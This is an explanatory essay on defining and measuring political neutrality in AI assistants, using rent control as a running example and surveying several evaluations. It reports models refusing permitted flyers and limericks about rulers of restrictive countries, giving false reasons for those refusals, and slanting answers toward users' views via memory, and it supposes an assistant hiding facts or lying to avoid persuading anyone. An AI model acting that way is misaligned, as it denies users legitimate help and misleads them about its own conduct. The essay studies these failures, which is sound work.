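In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposes a standard called maximum equal approval. As many people as possible on each side of a debate should say that an answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage should be the same on each side. They don't have to agree with the answer, and they know it may include other views.

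Stray first considers a strict form of outcome neutrality, under which an assistant would never change anybody's vote. A developer could train such an assistant by measuring how people planned to vote before and after a conversation and penalising any shift. But the assistant would then have a reason to keep good arguments from persuading people, and it might hide facts or lie to prevent that.

Suppose a developer has three drafts of an answer on rent control and surveys supporters and critics of the policy about each draft.

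| Draft | Supporters who approve | Critics who approve | Lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the tenants' case | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Both cases in detail | 62% | 60% | 60% |
| A few vague sentences | 30% | 30% | 30% |

If the percentages must match exactly, the vague draft wins, even though both sides like the detailed one twice as much. Stray avoids this result by choosing the answer with the highest approval that all sides can reach at once. This means comparing the lower figure for each draft, so the detailed draft wins with 60%. Exact equality would also be impossible to check, because with 500 people surveyed on each side, a gap of two points could easily be chance.

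The rule also protects the smaller side. If supporters made up 70% of the public and the developer counted everyone's approval together, the tenants' draft would get 68% and the detailed draft about 61%. A developer that trained its assistant on users' ratings without separating the sides could make this mistake without noticing.

Now suppose a third group approves of an answer only if it includes the false claim that no city with rent control has ever built a new flat. The developer writes a fourth draft that includes this claim, then repeats the survey.

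| Draft | Supporters | Other critics | Third group | Lowest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the tenants' case | 80% | 40% | 1% | 1% |
| Both cases in detail | 62% | 60% | 2% | 2% |
| A few vague sentences | 30% | 30% | 4% | 4% |
| Both cases plus the false claim | 20% | 35% | 50% | 20% |

The false draft wins because it is the only one the third group can accept. Rejecting inaccurate drafts before the survey would prevent this, but the vague draft would then beat the detailed one by 4% to 2%. The third group would be choosing between the accurate answers even though no accurate answer can satisfy it.

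The developer therefore has to rule out false claims and stop counting approval that depends on them. It can still include the third group's accurate points about new building, since other critics share them. This fix is easy to defend when anyone can check the claim against building records, but harder when researchers disagree. A developer that is allowed to discard a group's approval has much the same power as the librarian in Belleville who rejected a rival church's document as inaccurate.

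### Who counts as a side?

The survey also depends on how the developer groups people. If it compares Democrats with Republicans, an answer could satisfy 60% of each party and still seem unfair to most tenants. If it compares tenants with landlords, it leaves out people who would move to the city if there were more flats. They have a large interest in the question but no association to speak for them.

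Other people reject the choice between the two camps. Someone who wants the city to build public housing may think the argument about rent control is a distraction. An answer that divides its space between supporters and critics can be fair to both and still leave out this person's view.

A developer can reduce the problem by asking people in the survey which important view is missing. That would reveal the view of the supporter of public housing, but not that of the person who hasn't moved to the city yet. Campaigners who understood the rule could also withhold their approval to move the answer closer to their own position. Stray doesn't expect ideal results every time and defends the standard as a democratic default for cases where nobody has more specific knowledge.

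### Eight approximations

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, doubt that any standard could produce complete neutrality, because silence favours whichever side is already stronger and a moderate view is still a political position. But they borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it. Some apply to a single answer, some to everything one assistant writes, and one to all the assistants on the market.

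| Applies to | Technique | What it would mean for rent control | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | The assistant declines to discuss it | The user learns nothing |
| One answer | Avoidance | It gives related facts, such as when the law passed | The user's question remains open |
| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | It sets out every reasonable view | Somebody must decide what is reasonable |
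| One answer | Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the answer as biased | The bias may still persuade people |
| One assistant | Uniform neutrality | It treats all users and comparable topics alike | Answers fit each user less well |
| One assistant | Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's own leaning | Users hear less from the other side |
| One assistant | System transparency | The developer publishes the assistant's known leanings | The leanings remain |
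| All assistants | Neutrality through diversity | Different assistants lean different ways | Users must know the leanings and compare |

Developers can measure how close a model's answers are to the political middle, which makes it tempting to treat the middle as neutral. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a test of six models on 107 political issues before Sweden's election. The researchers collected about 148,000 texts and compared their positions with the parties' positions. The models didn't clearly favour any party and were often near the middle of Swedish politics, except for Grok, which deviated on migration, crime and gender.

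That is reassuring about party favouritism, but the middle depends on which parties exist, so it differs between Sweden and Texas. A text can also take a middle position without telling the reader about any other. An answer that recommends mild rent control is centrist, but its readers won't learn why others want strict rent control or none.

### Reasonable views and due weight

Reasonable pluralism comes closest to viewpoint diversity inside one answer. Fisher and colleagues relate it to Overton pluralism, which Taylor Sorensen and colleagues proposed in 2024 and which is named after the Overton window, the range of views that people treat as acceptable in public debate. By this standard, an answer about rent control should cover all the views in that range without favoring one.

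Which views an answer should include depends on what "reasonable" means. The philosopher John Rawls, from whom the idea comes, deliberately left the term vague. If it means widely held views, the answer may have to include popular mistakes. If it means views supported by good evidence, the developer has to judge the evidence, which pluralism was supposed to help it avoid.

An assistant can also mislead by covering too many views. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights bans torture, for example, and an answer that gives equal room to the cases for and against torture makes the ban seem more disputed than it is. Fisher and colleagues included questions based on the Declaration in their tests of several models, and decided in advance that these questions should get direct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead presented several viewpoints 68.8% of the time, while GPT-4o answered 64.6% of the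 human-rights questions directly. Both models are now old. GPT-4o also classified all the answers, and human checkers agreed with its labels only 75% of the time.

That is false balance about values. False balance about facts is easier to spot. For example, an answer might give one paragraph to thirty careful studies that found a law reduced building and one paragraph to two studies that found it didn't.

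Wikipedia's editors have long faced this problem, because an encyclopedia article also combines many sources in one text. Their rule of due weight gives each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) draws on Wikipedia's policy to define neutrality as presenting all significant viewpoints fairly and proportionally, without exaggerating fringe views or stating seriously contested claims as facts. OpenAI's *Model Spec* has a similar rule about how much attention each side gets.

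Due weight and maximum equal approval would often produce different answers, because due weight depends on how many sources hold each view, while maximum equal approval depends on whether people on each side approve of the answer. In the rankings example, four of the six economists opposed rent control and two supported it. Due weight would give the opponents' view twice as much space, but equal space may do better in Stray's survey if respondents who support rent control would otherwise feel unfairly treated.

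Each standard suits a different part of the question. The answer should divide its space between the two sides according to the evidence on whether a law reduced building, even if one side dislikes the result. Whether keeping a pensioner at home is worth the loss of a new flat is a question of values, which Bunge would leave to the user. If most of the published sources come from economists who care about construction, an assistant that followed them here would be copying their priorities. A better test for this part is whether people with different priorities recognise their own in the answer.

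OpenAI's rules separate factual questions from moral ones, but a single sentence often mixes them. "Rent control fails because it reduces building" contains a factual claim and a judgement that building is the measure of success. An assistant could write "Most studies of this law found less building afterwards" and then "People disagree about whether keeping tenants in their homes justifies that reduction." Separating the two lets readers check the factual claim and make up their own minds about the moral question.

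Due weight was also made for long articles. A view that appears in 5% of reliable sources would get 300 words in a 6,000-word article, but seven or eight in a 150-word answer. The assistant has to round that up to a sentence or down to nothing. If it rounds down, it can still tell the user that it has left out some minority views and offer to explain them.

Wikipedia also has the advantage of public arguments among its editors about how much weight to give each view. A reader who thinks an article neglects tenants can read earlier arguments on its talk page and start a new discussion there, but an assistant's answers have no such page.

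### Different answers for different people

An assistant can write a balanced answer for each user and still tell different users different things. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) tested this with 160 ChatGPT users in five American states, just before the November midterm elections. Each person asked the same questions from their own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges scored every answer from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side), without knowing which answers used memory.

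With memory on, the answers moved slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations. Personalised answers differed from ordinary ones by only about a tenth of a point more, on the seven-point scale, than ordinary answers differed from each other. ChatGPT told users how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Its sources and tone barely changed, so the researchers attribute the slant to what the answers emphasised.

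In Fisher and colleagues' terms, memory moved ChatGPT slightly from uniform towards reflective neutrality. Reflective neutrality treats users alike only in that each hears something agreeable. A Democrat and a Republican may both approve of the answers they get, and a survey that asked people only about their own answer would find high and equal approval. To apply Stray's standard properly, the developer has to show both groups the same text.

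Memory also has good uses, such as saving a tenant from naming their city every time. The developer could let the assistant use remembered facts like that but have it ignore remembered opinions when it describes evidence.

### Could a variety of assistants replace balance in each one?

The last of the eight techniques is to seek balance across assistants rather than within each answer. Fisher and colleagues suggest that people might get a balanced picture from a market of assistants with different leanings, as they can from several newspapers that each lean one way. This approach has a legal advantage in the United States, where the First Amendment makes it hard for the government to require balance from any one company.

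They define the technique as requiring the variance among different assistants' answers to the same question to exceed some threshold. Variance is a poor measure of choice, though, because a single outlier can make an otherwise uniform market look diverse. If five of six assistants score 0 on a political scale and the other scores 6, the variance is 5. If the six score −2, −1, 0, 0, 1 and 2, the variance is only about 1.7, although users have a much better range to choose from.

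The formula also leaves out how many people use each assistant. If nine in ten people use the one that came with their phone, they will rarely encounter the other leanings. And people who pick an assistant for its politics will probably pick one that agrees with them, so the market could be diverse while each user hears one side. Newspapers have the same problem, but most readers know roughly what a newspaper's politics are. Fisher and colleagues accept that their proposal requires developers to publish their systems' leanings, which few do, and suggest a "political nutrition label" that would list them along several dimensions.

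Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, also want competing models, for a different reason. The methods that stop a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre or criticising a ruling party. If only a few companies control the main models, a government needs to pressure only those few. They report that China's internet regulator requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions that their models must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

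But competing companies may still share a source of bias. Governments that censor the web also change the text that foreign models learn from, and Ball and Hackemann cite evidence that Western models censor their answers when people write to them in Chinese. A user who switches from one company's assistant to another's may find the same information missing from both.

### How developers test for even-handedness

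OpenAI and Anthropic have both published definitions of political fairness and tests for it. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. On the border with Mexico, for instance, one version asks about its role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, and another begins "Our country is being invaded". A second model then grades the answers for five faults:

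- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the assistant's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist, unless the user asked for one side
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Among OpenAI's older models, o3 had the worst score, 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% better than their predecessors. The models did well on neutral or slightly slanted questions and worse on emotional ones, especially liberal ones. Even OpenAI's own examples of good answers scored above zero.

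OpenAI also applied the test to real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. But most of ChatGPT's answers had nothing to do with politics. If one answer in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones. The test left out web search, so it couldn't detect an assistant that wrote fairly from a biased set of pages.

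Anthropic's published aims include a version of Stray's idea. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the company says it wants Claude to be able to describe each side's views in terms that side would recognise and support, which it calls passing an Ideological Turing Test. It also wants Claude to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, avoid volunteering political opinions and give several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Businesses that build on Claude don't have to follow these standards.

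To test the models, Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair contains requests for the same kind of help on opposite political sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. A Claude model then grades whether the two replies are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also records whether each reply acknowledges the other side and whether the tested model refused.

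| Model, November 2025 | Even-handed | Acknowledged opposing views | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | – | – |
| Llama 4 | 66% | 31% | 9% |

(A dash means Anthropic's text gives no figure.) The comparison wasn't quite equal, because Anthropic gave its own models standing instructions to be even-handed and ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any standing instructions.

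Anthropic has kept using the test. Its *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model that it released in September. Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without standing instructions, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Most of the improvement came on requests for funny stories that argue a political position and requests that the model try to persuade the user.

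These scores mainly measure whether an assistant serves both sides equally well, not whether one answer contains both sides. An assistant that wrote a one-sided essay for every user could score 100% if the essays were equally good. That is the right result when people ask for one-sided essays, but the score is little help in judging how the assistant would answer the tenant who asks whether rent control works. The figures for opposing views come closer to measuring balance within an answer, but they share the weakness of the library audits because a reply can acknowledge the other side with a single "however" and still treat it badly.

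The test could even reward false balance. Among other things, the grader checks whether the evidence in both replies is similarly strong. If the evidence on a law's effect on building favors one side, an honest assistant will have less to offer one of the two users and may lose points. A developer could avoid this by having experts mark the topics on which the evidence is unequal, then grading replies on those topics for accuracy instead.

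Both companies use AI models as graders, and Anthropic ran checks on its grader. GPT-5 agreed with the Claude grader on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% agreement between human graders in a similar test. Models that agree may still share a blind spot. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* also reports a systematic difference between the two models, in that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

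Favoring one side is also a different fault from being dishonest, and David Rozado and Philip Tetlock separate the two as viewpoint preference and epistemic integrity. A model might prefer rent control and still report the evidence against it accurately, as a good reference librarian would. Another might have no preference but exaggerate for whichever side the user is on, and it could still do well on paired requests because it exaggerates equally for both sides.

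A tester could look for the second fault by writing two imaginary housing studies with the same method and the same flaws, including a small sample, but with one favourable to rent control and the other unfavourable. If the assistant points out the small sample in only one study, it is applying two standards of evidence. If it mentions the problem in neither, it is treating the studies equally but missing a flaw in both.

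### Refusing to criticise rulers

American topics dominate both companies' tests. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, covered a wider range of places. Its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes a March 2026 test of ten models from six companies. The researchers chose five places that punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that mostly don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). For each place, they asked the models to write a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about four targets, such as the head of state and the government.

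The models refused 14% of these requests about the freer places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The researchers sent every request in English from Australia, where the restrictive laws don't apply. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports, for example, that Claude wrote pamphlets against President Trump and King Charles but declined to write them against Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader.

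Some models gave false reasons for refusing. They cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, then criticised Trump or King Charles by name. This is worse than an unexplained refusal, because a user who believes the explanation will think the rule applies to everyone.

The researchers also asked for yes-or-no opinions, and the models that gave them were more likely to recommend supporting the freer governments, so sympathy for the restrictive governments doesn't explain the refusals. These models were also more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive places, often because of the danger. A test of the models' political preferences would have shown a lean towards free governments, but not that those governments' critics got more help.

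Danger is sometimes a serious concern. A flyer can put somebody in a Thai prison, and an assistant should warn a user who may not know that. But it can give the warning and still write the flyer, and the warning makes less sense for a limerick that somebody in Brisbane wants to read to friends. By Asheim's test, a developer that refuses both requests because they might cause trouble is closer to a censor than a selector.

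The study can't show where the difference came from. Training text, safety training and deliberate restrictions could all contribute. The researchers tested models directly, not the apps that most people use, and most of those models now have successors. When they demanded a yes or no and a model gave both sides equal room instead, they counted that as a refusal. An answer that satisfies Overton pluralism would therefore have been counted as a refusal too, though this doesn't affect the figures for flyers and limericks.

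The language of the question can also affect the answer. ABC News describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. In English, ChatGPT replied that China is not generally considered one. In Chinese, it replied that the answer depends on how you define democracy. Each reply might seem reasonable by itself, so the unfairness is apparent only when someone compares them.

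The Oversight Board wants developers to tell users when a law or a government's request has influenced an answer, and to name the country and the restriction. That would help with deliberate restrictions, but it can't help much with habits a model picked up from its training text, since the developer may not know about them until somebody runs a test like this one.

### Grokipedia and Wikipedia

In October 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written entirely by its model Grok, as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia. Readers can directly compare a text that many people negotiated with one that a model wrote on the same subject.

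Vlahos and colleagues compared the two encyclopedias' English articles on 1,394 politicians who served in government between 2016 and 2023. Four models rated each article on a five-point scale from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favour. The researchers then looked for links between these ratings and the ideology of the politician's party, using a database compiled by human experts.

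| Judge | Grokipedia articles rated neutral | Wikipedia articles rated neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 15.2% | 34.7% |
| Grok | 65.6% | 70.0% |
| Mistral | 79.2% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek | 84.2% | 89.7% |

Every judge rated Wikipedia neutral more often than Grokipedia, including Grok, which wrote Grokipedia. Grokipedia was more favourable to economically right-wing politicians and less favourable to supporters of gay rights. Wikipedia was more favourable to politicians who supported gay rights and immigration. Party ideology explained 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and about 6% in Wikipedia's.

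The judges used a definition of neutrality based on Wikipedia's own policy, which might seem to have given Wikipedia an unfair advantage. When the researchers repeated the test on 100 pairs of articles without the definition, the judges gave the same rating 86% of the time. A more serious problem is that nobody compared the judges' ratings with those of human readers.

The ratings also can't show what an article should have contained. An unfavourable article about a politician who took bribes may be fair. Comparing two articles about the same person solves part of this problem, because the person's record is the same in both cases. If Grokipedia consistently describes right-wing politicians more favourably than Wikipedia does, their records can't explain the difference. But the comparison doesn't show which encyclopedia is closer to the truth, and both could be wrong.

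For a developer testing its own assistant, the judges' disagreement matters as much as the result. All four gave the same rating to only 24% of the articles, although they seldom differed by more than one point. Claude rated a quarter of the articles neutral, while DeepSeek rated 87% neutral. A company that used only DeepSeek could therefore call most of its articles neutral, while a critic who used only Claude could call most of the same articles biased.
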